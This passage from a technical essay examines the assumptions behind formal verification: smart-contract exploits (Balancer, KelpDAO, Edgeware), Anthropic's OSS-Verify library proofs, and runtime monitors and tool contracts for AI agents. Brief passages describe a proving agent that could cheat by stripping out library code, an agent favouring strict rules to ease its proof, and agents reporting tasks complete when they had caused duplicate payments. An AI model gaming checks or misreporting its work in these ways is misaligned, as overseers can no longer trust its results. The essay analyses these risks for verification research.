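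Ackee's *safe smart account audit summary* describes a flaw in Safe's wallet-creation contract that earlier formal verification and audits had missed. An attacker could create a user's wallet before the user did and leave out a follow-up action the user had requested. Fuzzing exposed the flaw, and Safe's developers removed the affected function. No existing wallets were affected.

### Code that changed after the check

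A proof applies to one exact version of a program, and it carries over to changed code only if somebody runs it again or shows that the changes cannot affect it. Runtime Verification worked from a snapshot of Safe version 1.0.0 and found critical problems. Safe's developers changed the code to fix them, and changed it again before releasing the version Bybit used. In Bybit's case the changes made no difference, because the attackers relied on the signers.

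The flaw in Balancer's pool was already in the code when Certora did its verification work in 2022. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenZeppelin, say that the flaw entered the code in July 2021, after their company had audited earlier versions. Trail of Bits also found that the code it reviewed in April 2021 did not have the flaw. It reviewed the pool again in September 2022, but that review excluded the library containing the pool's mathematics.

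For Balancer's version 3, Balancer and Certora agreed not to tie the work to one fixed version of the code. Certora's *Balancer V3* explains that the code changed significantly during the work, so the review covered several versions from 3 August to 4 September 2024. That December, Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) listed three serious flaws, each of which could let someone drain the Vault. The published summaries do not show whether these flaws were in code that Certora had verified or in code that Balancer added later. Finding out would require comparing the versions line by line.

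The lending service Euler lost about $197 million after a late change to its code, though the checks at issue were audits. Euler's developers had added a function that let users donate their deposits to the service's reserves. The function did not check whether donors could still cover their loans. In March 2023 an attacker used it to make one account insolvent on purpose, then used a second account to take over the first one's assets at a discount. The attacker later returned most of the money. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* includes Euler among the cases where the affected code was newer than the audit, outside its scope, or on a path that reviewers had not fully explored.

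If a proof report identifies the exact source code, anyone can compile that source and compare the result with the contract on the blockchain, as block explorers do. Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* describes a similar practice, in which the company ties each proof to a fingerprint of the compiled program. This comparison would show users whether the proof is about the program holding their money, though it would not reveal a missing property like Balancer's. With a wallet like Bybit's, users would also need to check which program the wallet currently points to.

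### KelpDAO's single signer

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether and can be used on several blockchains. When someone moves rsETH off Ethereum, a contract keeps the original tokens and releases them only when a message reports that the owner has given up the copies elsewhere. An Ethereum contract cannot see other blockchains, so it relies on outside signers to confirm that such messages are genuine. LayerZero, the messaging system KelpDAO used, calls these signers Decentralized Verifier Networks. "Verifier" has yet another meaning here, since the signers prove nothing about code.

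KelpDAO's settings listed only one signer, whose approval was required. On 18 April 2026 an attacker who had compromised that signer made the contract release 116,500 rsETH, worth $292 million, in a single transaction. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says that the contract did exactly what its designers intended. The article mentions audits of KelpDAO's contracts but no formal verification, so the case does not count as a failure of verified code.

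A proof might have done little to prevent this exploit. In the notation A, S ⊢ G, S would be the contract and its settings, G the statement that the contract releases tokens only when someone has given up the same number elsewhere, and A the assumption that the signer approves only genuine messages. G can't be proved without A, and with one signer, a single compromised machine makes A false. If the settings had required two independent signers, only one of them would have needed to be honest.

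The theft also put lending services at risk. Aave and other lenders accepted rsETH as collateral, and Runtime Verification says that the attacker used Aave to turn the stolen tokens into a position that was hard to reverse. As with Curve's shares, a proof about a lending contract would normally assume that the token's reported price is correct. Suppose a lender lends 75 ether against tokens reported to be worth 100. If traders discover that the tokens aren't fully backed and their value drops to 60, the lender is short by 15 ether, even though its contract followed its rules.

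It has not been established whether this happened to a verified lender. Certora (2020) verified the main contracts of Aave's second version more than five years before the theft, and the report does not cover later versions. Runtime Verification does not say how much the lenders lost. The false assumption about backing is therefore a plausible danger, but Aave does not yet belong on a list of verified contracts that failed.

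### An account that was supposed to be empty

In 2019 Edgeware, a blockchain project, invited people to lock up ether for a time. Its contract created a new account for each deposit, sent the money there, and cancelled the whole operation unless the new account's balance exactly equalled the deposit. Park (2019), in *How Formal Verification Could Help to Prevent Gridlock Bug*, explains that the programmers had assumed a new account always starts with a zero balance.

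A new account on Ethereum does not always start empty, because anyone can work out its address in advance and send money there before it exists. If an attacker sends one unit to the next address and a user then deposits 5 ether, the new account holds 5 ether plus one unit, and the check that its balance equals the deposit fails. The failure cancels the whole operation, including the creation of the account, so the next user's deposit goes to the same address and fails too. An attacker could therefore block all deposits by spending one unit and a small fee. People had already locked up hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of ether when the problem became public. Edgeware deployed a corrected contract alongside the old one.

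A prover could have made the same mistake as the programmers. If its model gave every new account a balance of zero, it could have proved that the deposit function works. Park's company, Runtime Verification, instead uses a detailed model of the Ethereum machine and applies it to the bytecode. According to Park, exploring every path through the function gives four main outcomes:

| Situation at the new address | Outcome |
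|---|---|
| No account exists | The deposit succeeds, as intended |
| An empty account exists | The deposit succeeds |
| An account holding money but no code exists | The balance check fails |
| An account that has code or has already been active exists | Creating the new account fails |

Somebody still has to decide which of these outcomes an attacker can bring about. Park judged that only the third was a practical danger.

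### Verifiers as witnesses

Runtime Verification sells this kind of analysis, and Park wrote after the Edgeware bug was public, when it was easy to know where to look. The claim is still credible because Park shows the faulty lines, the Ethereum rule they don't account for, and the path on which they fail, all of which readers can check without trusting the company. Park also concedes that deciding which outcomes are dangerous takes skill and manual work.

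The company's argument about KelpDAO is weaker. The company says that a formal model of the whole system would have included the signer as a component, and that the team would then have asked what happens if an attacker controls it. But a model includes only what its builders put in, and the builders of Sancus_V's model left out some of the attackers' powers. After the theft, the security company Blockaid, whose analysis the article relies on, called the single signer an unacceptable risk, which can be recognized without mathematics. A checklist covering the number of signers a bridge needs would have exposed the same problem with far less effort. The company acknowledges in the article that formal modelling does not guarantee safety, and ends by inviting readers to contact it about its services.

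Nethermind also sells proofs and admits that its view is "not disinterested", but it makes several points against its own interest. It says that formal verification is uneconomical for most software, that around 80% of the previous year's losses came from causes outside the contracts, such as stolen keys, and that attackers exploited Balancer despite proofs about parts of it. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* gives some support to the claim about losses, reporting that nine of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects had causes that a contract audit would not normally cover.

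Nethermind estimates that faults in code cost $500 million to $700 million in 2025, and that the whole industry almost certainly spends less than $100 million a year on formal verification. This comparison supports spending more only to the extent that proofs would have prevented those losses. Balancer's $128 million loss is roughly a fifth of the estimated losses, and Certora had already verified parts of the contract that failed.

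## What if the proof covers only one way of calling the code?

AI agents can now write proofs, so Nethermind's view that formal verification is uneconomical for most software may soon be out of date. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's Frontier Red Team and Theorem, a formal-methods company, describe OSS-Verify, a project in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library runs only when another program calls it, so its environment includes its callers as well as the processor and the operating system. Each OSS-Verify theorem is about one particular caller.

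### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source libraries with enormous numbers of random inputs. For each library, somebody writes at least one harness, a short piece of code that takes the fuzzer's bytes and passes them to the library in a few calls. *Pre-QED* describes how OSS-Verify turns a harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V processors. It adds checks that crash the program if it makes an invalid memory access or does something the C standard leaves undefined.
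2. A tool combines this program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq (formerly Coq), and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library. The tool then generates a new statement for the changed program, and Claude proves that instead.

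An agent could cheat in the last step by removing so much of the library that nothing is left to crash. To discourage this, the developers penalise changes, give extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and audit a log of every change.

The finished theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB. For each one, the program ends normally, with no invalid memory access or failed assertion, however the modelled Linux responds and wherever it places the data in memory. Some harnesses also check that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, and for those the theorem covers that too.

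The project applied this method to 239 harnesses. According to the Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody has to read the proofs if three conditions hold. The harness and the theorem statement must express what people want from the library. The models of RISC-V and Linux must match the real ones. Rocq's checker must be sound, and so must the compiler, operating system and hardware it depends on.

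Proving facts about compiled code removes the need to trust the C compiler, but only for that one RISC-V program. Most phones and personal computers have Arm or x86 processors, so they run different machine code compiled from the same source. The model also leaves out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at run time, and faulty hardware. Where Claude had to repair a library, the theorem covers the repaired version, so users benefit only once they have it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no repairs, along with statements Claude could not prove, and has invited others to check the work.

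### Two reads from one stream

*Pre-QED* comes from a team at the National University of Singapore that has worked on fuzzing for more than a decade. The team accepts that the proofs are correct but objects that each proof covers only one way of using a library. The paper's example is a small library that reads a stream of bytes in pieces. A program opens the stream and receives a handle, which records the stream's size and the current position. Each read copies some bytes and moves the position forward.

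If a program asks for more bytes than remain, the library should reduce the request. The library in the example has a bug here, because it compares the request with the size of the whole stream. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice:

| | First read | Second read |
|---|---|---|
| Position before the read | 0 | 40 |
| Bytes remaining | 64 | 24 |
| Most bytes the library will copy | 64 | 64 |
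| Bytes copied | 40 | 40 |
| Bytes copied from past the end | 0 | 16 |

The harness opens the stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. At position 0, the whole stream remains to be read, so the faulty comparison gives the right answer for every input and the proof succeeds. But such libraries are meant for reading a stream in pieces, and a program that does so may receive 16 bytes of unrelated data or crash.

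In the notation A, S ⊢ G, S is the library and the harness together, and G is the claim that this combination never crashes. The theorem needs no assumption about other callers because it doesn't cover them. A programmer makes the false assumption when concluding from the theorem that the library is safe in another program. This follows only if that program calls the library the way the harness does.

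It is easy to mistake a proof about one way of calling the code for a proof about the code in general. The headline of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) is about verifying 123 libraries, but the theorems are about 239 programs that use those libraries. The article's summary refers more carefully to security properties. Similarly, the main theorem about lean-zip covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, and IronFleet's specification required less than many users would expect.

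The Singapore team constructed the two-read example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show that OSS-Verify missed a bug in a real library. But real libraries do have bugs that depend on how a program calls them. In 2022 the developers of zlib fixed one, CVE-2022-37434. A program can get the optional information at the start of a compressed file by calling inflateGetHeader and providing memory for the result. If the information was too long for that memory and arrived over several calls to the decompression function, zlib could write past the end. The bug did not affect programs that never called inflateGetHeader, so a proof about a harness that never called it could have succeeded with the bug still there. The crash in seL4 on 32-bit Arm also required a particular series of calls, each of which the kernel allowed.

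### What the harness proofs achieve

The best defence of OSS-Verify is that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. A proof about a harness is also strictly stronger than the test it replaces.

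There is also a good security argument for keeping the calls fixed. Someone who sends a malicious file usually controls its bytes, while the programmer of the receiving program has already chosen the calls. If that program uses the library as the harness does, the theorem covers everything the attacker can vary. The argument is weaker for network data, because an attacker can split a message into two packets, and a program that reads data as it arrives may then make two calls where the harness makes one.

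Finding bugs does not show that none remain. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) made this point three weeks before Anthropic published OSS-Verify. It discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked Claude to formalise another of the company's programs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for Runtime Verification, welcomed the result but said that such a run does not yet establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification and the assumptions.

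The hundreds of bugs arguably support the Singapore team as well. They turned up in call sequences that fuzzers had already been testing, so untested sequences probably contain more.

The team also calls OSS-Verify's specifications shallow, which is fair for a harness that checks only for crashes. But in two cases the project checked more than that. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's version of zlib meets the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard interpreter. The two interpreters agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random test programs, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

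### Generating every legal caller

A harness can cover more ways of calling the library by varying the order of the calls, but it is useful only if it is limited to legal sequences. If the order were random, the harness in the stream example would soon read from a stream that nobody had opened. The program would crash and the theorem would be false, but the caller would be at fault.

*Pre-QED* proposes a "verification harness" that treats its input as a list of instructions for a caller. Suppose 1 means "open", 2 means "read" and is followed by a number of bytes, and 3 means "close". Ignoring the contents of the stream, the input 1, 2, 40, 2, 40, 3 then produces a caller that opens the handle, reads 40 bytes twice, and closes it. The harness tracks whether the handle is open and skips any instruction that would break the rules. Every input therefore corresponds to a legal caller, and every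 legal caller should correspond to some input. The theorem is still that the program never crashes, so OSS-Verify's tools can process the new harness without modification. The theorem is false for the faulty library, and trying to prove it should expose the bug.

Some of the rules concern data, such as never asking for more bytes than the receiving memory can hold. Others concern order, and the Singapore team writes these in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold before or after what. For a single handle, two formulas cover the order of opening, reading and closing as far as reads are concerned:

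¬read W open

□ (close → ○ (¬read W open))

The sign ¬ means "no", and W means that the condition on its left holds until the event on its right happens, or forever if that event never happens. The first formula forbids reading before the stream is open. In the second, □ means "at every step" and ○ means "from the next step on", so after each close the program cannot read until it opens the stream again. Both formulas allow two reads in a row.

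A harness can enforce such rules because each violation happens at a specific call, which the harness can block. This does not work for the rule that a program must eventually close every handle, because however long a handle has been open, the program might still close it later.

The team has AI agents work out the rules from a library's code and documentation. One agent writes the harness and improves it by measuring how much of the library's code it runs, while another writes the temporal formulas and tests them on examples. A final stage makes the harness and formulas agree. The team then checked the harnesses by hand and published them for 29 libraries.

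Agents are attractive for this work because people write such rules slowly. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the number of handwritten contracts for Rust's standard library barely grew after about October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services then built Autoharness, which calls each suitable function by itself with arbitrary inputs. *HarnessLLM* (2026) instead takes sequences of calls from a Rust library's existing tests and makes their arguments arbitrary.

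Both tools are for Rust, but the same ideas would have different effects on the stream library:

| Method | Calls covered | Would it expose the two-read bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing fuzz harness | Open, read 64 bytes, close | No |
| Existing tests with arbitrary arguments | The sequences in the tests, with any request size | Only if a test reads twice |
| One function with arbitrary inputs | A single read from any position | Yes, but possibly with false alarms |
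| Verification harness | Every legal sequence | Yes |

Making the request size arbitrary does not expose the bug if the harness still reads only once, because a read from position 0 is safe at any size. Calling the read function with an arbitrary handle exposes it, since the position may be 40. But that also allows handles that no caller could have, such as one whose recorded size is larger than its data, and these can make a correct library appear faulty.

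### Why these proofs are harder

With a fixed harness, the prover can follow the calls in order and determine the library's state before each one. In the stream example, the position is always 0 at the only read. A verification harness makes legal calls in a loop, and any number of them may precede a given call, so the prover needs an invariant that every call preserves.

In a correct version of the stream library, the invariant includes the condition that an open handle's position never exceeds the stream's size. The proof needs a lemma for each kind of call. Opening a stream sets the position to 0, which satisfies the condition. A read moves the position forward by at most the number of bytes remaining, so the position cannot pass the end. In the faulty version, the second read moves the position from 40 to 80 in a 64-byte stream, so the lemma for reading is false.

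Real libraries need much longer invariants. A program may have several handles open at once, and the prover must then show that using one does not damage another. OSS-Verify's proofs are also about compiled code, so Claude would have to express this in terms of registers and memory addresses. The Singapore team has published its harnesses as challenges for other researchers' proving agents.

Even a successful proof would miss some well-behaved callers. OSS-Verify's model has only one thread, so the proof would not apply to a program that calls the library from several threads at once. The 64 MB limit on input would also limit the number of calls, though few programs are likely to make enough calls to reach it.

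### When the usage rules are wrong

A proof that uses a verification harness assumes that every caller follows a set of rules. This is a much weaker assumption than that every caller uses the library the way one test does, but the rules may be wrong.

If the rules for calling the library allow too much, the harness will misuse the library and may crash it. The proof then fails, so somebody is likely to investigate, though an agent might respond by adding a needless check to the library. If the rules forbid something that real programs do, the harness never tests it. For example, a rule that programs may read only once from each handle would bring back the original problem, and the proof would succeed without warning.

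An agent working partly from the library's code might notice that a second read can run past the end and conclude, in good faith, that callers are supposed to read only once. An agent under pressure to complete a proof would have another reason to prefer strict rules, because they leave less to prove. OSS-Verify avoids this danger by generating its statements mechanically from existing harnesses.

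An overly strict rule can be found by comparing the rules with programs that use the library, since a widely used program that breaks a rule suggests that either the rule or the program is wrong. Someone has to make this comparison for each new program anyway, because the theorem does not cover callers that break the rules, and a C compiler will not usually enforce them. Measuring how much code the harness runs would not reliably reveal an overly strict rule. In the stream example, the original fuzz harness already runs the faulty line whenever the stream is shorter than 64 bytes.

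## What does a contract for an AI agent's tool assume?

A proof about a library covers the library's code and relies on assumptions about its callers. With an AI agent, engineers can usually control which calls the agent makes but have to make assumptions about what the called code does, because that code often belongs to somebody else.

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that do things such as search a database, send an email or pay a customer. The model's input starts with a task and a written description of each tool. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. A surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the request and adds the tool's reply to the model's input. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools. The model can't observe the database or the bank account directly, so the replies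 are its only information about the effects of its actions.

### What a trace records and what a contract adds

A tool-call trace records, in order, an agent's tool calls and the replies it received. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a framework for checking traces, defines each entry as the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the entry's position in the sequence. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) defines a tool call as the agent's action, the tool's response, and the state of the world before and after. A trace contains the action and the response but neither state. The paper calls a tool atomic if its response faithfully reflects the change between the two states. Many real tools are not atomic, because networks time out and some operations stop halfway.

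A tool contract connects the trace to the world. It states when an agent may call a tool and what the call then does and does not change, so it is a component specification for code that no proof covers. Suppose a shop uses an agent to give refunds:

| Part of the contract | For the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Precondition | Somebody has approved the refund, and the shop has not already refunded the order |
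| Effect | If the reply is "ok", the tool has paid the customer the requested amount once |
| Frame condition | The call changes no other order and sets off no other payment |
| Meaning of an error | No money has moved |

The shop wants the agent to have approval and to refund each order at most once. A monitor, which is a program between the model and its tools, can enforce a version of this on the trace. For a single order, the rules are:

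¬refund W approval

□ (ok → ○ □ ¬refund)

The symbols mean the same as in the rules for the stream library. The first line is the approval rule, which forbids a refund request until approval has arrived. The second is the repeat rule, which forbids any refund request after one has returned "ok". The monitor blocks every call that would break a rule, so by induction on the number of calls, every trace satisfies both. The proof holds whatever calls the model attempts and doesn't require understanding the model.

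Both rules are about requests and replies, however, and the shop cares about money. The payments that result from the agent's calls for one order fall into three groups:

payments = those from calls that returned "ok" + those from calls that returned an error + those that the calls set off elsewhere

If the agent makes one call at a time, the repeat rule allows at most one "ok", which means one payment under the contract's effect clause. The second group adds no payments because of the error clause, and the third adds none because of the frame condition. The total is therefore at most one payment.

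In the notation A, S ⊢ G, S is the agent with its monitor, A is the tool contract, and G is the claim that the agent's calls lead to at most one payment per order. The two rules about traces follow from S alone, but G also depends on A, which the monitor cannot check from the trace.

### A $40 refund that costs $80

A single lost reply is enough to make the error clause false:

| What happens | Entry in the trace | Total paid |
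|---|---|---|
| A manager approves a refund of $40 | Approval | $0 |
| The agent requests the refund. The payment goes through, but the network loses the reply | Error: timed out | $40 |
| The agent requests the refund again | "ok" | $80 |

The trace contains an approval, a failed refund and a successful refund, so it satisfies both rules. The agent also behaved correctly under the contract, since an error was supposed to mean that no money had moved. The fault resembles one in Chapar, where a duplicated packet also took effect twice.

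Rewriting the error clause as "money may have moved" makes the contract true, but then nobody can prove G, because a retry might pay a second time. The monitor could instead allow only one request per order, whatever the reply. That would prevent double payment, but a customer whose request was lost would receive nothing.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) analyses this dilemma with a model that records effects in the world separately from what the runtime observes. After a timeout, the effect either happened or didn't, and "unknown" describes only the runtime's knowledge. If the runtime acts on a guess, repeating the call may pay the customer twice, assuming success may leave the customer unpaid, and trying to reverse the payment may take back money that never moved. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) gives the client an explicit "outcome unknown" result,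 which the client can resolve by using the original request's identifier to retry the request or ask about it.

An agent can also look for the payment before it retries. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper that does this, and it would have prevented the double refund in the table. But Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot always work. After a timeout, the request may be lost, or it may still be on its way to the payment service. The agent finds no payment in either case, so it cannot tell them apart. An agent that is sure to complete the refund when the request is lost must eventually send it again, so it will also resend a request that is only slow. If the original request then arrives, the customer gets $80. Waiting before the retry solves the problem only if somebody knows the longest time a request can take.

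### A queued job and a second agent

Suppose instead that "ok" means only that the tool has queued the refund. The agent tells the customer that the shop has paid, and closes the case. That night the payment fails because the customer's card has expired. The trace records one approved, successful refund, but no money has left the shop. The limit of one payment still holds, but the effect clause is false. The trace could therefore satisfy a rule such as "delete the customer's bank details only after paying the refund" even though the shop has deleted details it still needs. The tool has broken its specification, as the OCaml function did when it returned 0 although a Coq axiom specified at least 3.

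Suppose the tool works properly but also notifies a second agent, which handles complaints. The second agent finds an approved refund that nobody has marked as complete and pays the customer $40 itself. The first agent's call returns "ok" only after that payment. Each agent's trace contains one approval and one successful refund, but the customer has received $80. The frame condition was false, as it was for the vault whose payment allowed a callback.

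A single monitor watching both agents would not have stopped this. The repeat rule blocks a refund only after an earlier one has returned "ok", and the first call had not yet returned. The monitor would have to count each refund from the moment an agent requests it. AgentLTL's format makes the problem easy to miss because it records a call and its result as one entry, leaving no place for events between them. Trofimov and Novikov argue that rules for one agent cannot settle such conflicts. The shared resource, here the order being refunded, needs a declaration of which operations can safely happen in either sequence, or something has to make the agents take turns.

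### Contracts written in prose

The comparison with verified software is weaker in some respects. The processors and libraries in the earlier cases mostly stayed the same long enough for people to study them, and Ethereum's developers announced their change to gas prices in advance. An agent's tool may be a service on another company's computers, and its owner can change it at any time without telling anyone. A contract that was true when an engineer wrote it can then become false even if the agent, the monitor and the proof have not changed.

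Most tools also have no formal contract. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that gives each tool a name, an input format and a description in ordinary language. The model chooses tools by reading this information and cannot see their code. Descriptions in prose allow mistakes that a formal specification would expose. For example, a description might state that the refund tool returns an error if the payment fails. A reader can easily take this to mean that the payment has failed if the tool returns an error. The lost reply makes that reading false, although the description is still true.

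*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and at least one such tool on 35% of the servers. One tool described as giving weather forecasts looked up exchange rates instead. Another 2,170 tools had no description.

In the most common mismatch, the code did less than described. About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. These are failures of the frame condition, and they affected roughly one tool in 40. Shi and colleagues used a language model to make the comparisons, so the figures are estimates, but when people checked 400 of its judgments, they found only 13 errors. The researchers did not run the tools, so they could not measure how often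 a description was wrong about a particular call.

MCP also has four optional annotations that come closer to a formal contract. A server's developer can use them to mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat with the same arguments) or open-world (dealing with outside systems). Under the specification, these are hints that may not describe a tool's behaviour faithfully, and clients should not base decisions on hints from servers they don't trust. Trofimov and Novikov add that nothing enforces the annotations. They also leave out most of what the refund proof needs, including what an error means, whether "ok" means finished or queued, and how to find out what happened to an earlier request.

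A November 2025 revision of MCP added an experimental feature called tasks, which would help with the queued refund. The tool replies with a reference number, which the agent uses to ask for the final result. But if the network loses that reply, the agent never gets the number and is no better off than it was without tasks.

Many developers leave the annotations out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools and found no annotations on 58.8% of them. On each server in the sample, either all the tools had annotations or none did. Trofimov and Novikov found at least one annotation on 74% of 98,291 tools, but a single publisher supplied 45% of the 98,291 and annotated every one. Of the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one annotation. Neither study tested whether the annotations were true.

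### When the model misreads a reply

An ordinary program handles a tool's reply as its code prescribes, but a language model has to interpret the reply and may accept a wrong one or misinterpret a correct one.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. Most of the 1,920 trials included one deliberate fault. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that the tool was unavailable. Others left the tool's real effect unchanged but altered its reply, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

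Agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. Kraishan then told two of the models to check every result, which made no measurable difference. The six models are older and weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may detect more errors.

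A monitor protects against some of these mistakes. If the model misreads a refusal as an approval and requests a refund, the monitor can compare the request with the recorded reply and block the refund. But if the approval service wrongly replied "approved", the monitor will let the refund through, because it can only check the request against that false reply.

### What enforcement guarantees

Several research systems enforce rules on agents' tool calls, and some of their examples involve refunds. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), checks each call while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes the model try again.

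One rule that Agent-C enforces is that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card. In a test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions contained the rule. Agent-C looked up how the customer had paid and blocked the call. Across all the tests, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

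Agent-C can consult the tools' stored data as well as the trace, so its rules can cover facts that didn't appear in any earlier reply. But the 100% result is only about which calls the model makes. To draw conclusions about money, Kamath and colleagues have to assume that the stored data is accurate and that no other process changes it. In the refund example, the second agent changes that data, so the latter assumption is false.

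*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system in which each contract states what it assumes about the environment and what the agent must do if those assumptions hold. In one example, the environment must supply valid authorisation information, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. ContrAgent turns each contract into a small state machine that reads the trace and distinguishes a broken assumption from a failure by the agent to meet its obligation. When something goes wrong, this helps people decide whether to repair the agent or the service.

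ContrAgent can detect a broken assumption only if it leaves some sign in what ContrAgent can observe, which includes calls, replies and the model's inputs. A payment that went through after a timeout leaves no such sign, so if an engineer wrote "an error means no money moved" as an assumption, ContrAgent could not detect that it was false. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes, from replaying recorded attacks on agents, that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rules can express.

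Xiao and colleagues describe three related systems. AgentSpec applies rules when particular events occur. VeriGuard has a language model write the policy as code and formally verifies it before use. Agent Behavioral Contracts requires an agent to keep its contract with a certain probability. These methods offer different kinds of assurance about the agent, but none about the tool. Even a perfect proof of VeriGuard's policy code would not establish what happens after the policy allows a call.

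Researchers can also analyse the system that an agent calls. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), Jiang, Yu and colleagues studied four protocols using Tamarin, the program used in the 2020 analysis of WPA2. They assumed that the agent might repeat requests or change their details, so any protection had to come from the protocol. Their 86 checks reproduced 46 known or test cases and produced 40 new findings. Many violations appeared only with retries, simultaneous sessions, reused credentials or delayed payments. For each violation, they added the missing requirement to their model and proved that the property then held.

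This approach could make part of a tool contract a theorem instead of an assumption. The theorem would still be about a protocol's specification, which a company's payment service might not follow.

### How often replies and effects differ

The best measurements come from Li, who built six simulated services, including billing and email, and kept a hidden record of every effect. Nine models performed everyday tasks while Li interfered with their requests, for a total of 25,930 runs under various conditions. In the main experiment, the six strongest models were told to do everything exactly once. They still caused duplicates at very different rates:

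| What happened to the request | Reply to the agent | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported a failure | Server error | 8% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

The 0.5% reflects well on the agents. A fixed program that relied on the refund contract would have retried after every timeout, whereas the strongest models usually checked whether the request had succeeded before repeating it. Checking didn't help when the request was still in transit, as Li's proof predicts.

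The 74% is the most serious result for proofs about traces. When the network delivers a request twice, the trace contains only one call and one success, so no rule about traces could detect the duplicate. An agent can prevent the duplicate only by attaching an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request, but most of the services' tools did not accept one. When Li changed every tool to accept keys, the overall duplicate rate for four of the models fell from 28% to 4%.

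Agents caused more duplicates when they could check whether a request had taken effect than when they couldn't. If a tool offered no way to look up past actions, the strongest models usually asked a person for help, and they caused duplicates in 13% of the runs where a request had taken effect despite an error. With a way to check, the rate was about 30%, because agents trusted a lookup that could not yet show the effect.

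Li also tested a common type of software that automatically repeats failed requests before returning an error to the model. This lowered the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Because one call by the model can then result in several requests to the service, a trace recorded at the model's end is incomplete. The agents' reports were no better as evidence. In the main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate.

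Li's refund tool, unlike the charging and email tools, is idempotent, so a second request for the same refund has no effect and the $80 example could not occur there. The rates cover only runs in which Li caused a fault, so they do not measure how often real services lose replies or deliver requests twice.

Evidence from real tools mostly concerns missing information. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 scientific databases that agents can search, and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but left out or distorted something the task needed. Most of these faults began in the databases' public interfaces or in the code connecting them to the agent, and only a few were misreadings by the agent. A typical danger is a search that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records with no sign that more exist. If the refund agent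 searched past refunds this way, it could miss an earlier refund and conclude that the shop had never refunded the order. Singh and colleagues chose the databases because their documentation suggested faults, so the 91 cases don't show how often such tools fail in general.

Nobody appears to have measured how often tools in everyday use return a reply that does not match what they did. These studies include no case of a real customer receiving two refunds from an agent. An engineer who relies on the clause "an error means no money moved" would therefore have to test the particular payment service to learn how likely the clause is to be false.

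## How can environment assumptions be tested, monitored or removed?

An agent's trace can't confirm that an error from somebody else's payment service means no money moved. Engineers who verify kernels, processors and libraries rely on similar assumptions about parts they did not write. They can test such an assumption, rewrite the proof so that it assumes less, watch for violations while the system runs, or verify the part itself.

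### Comparing the model with the real component

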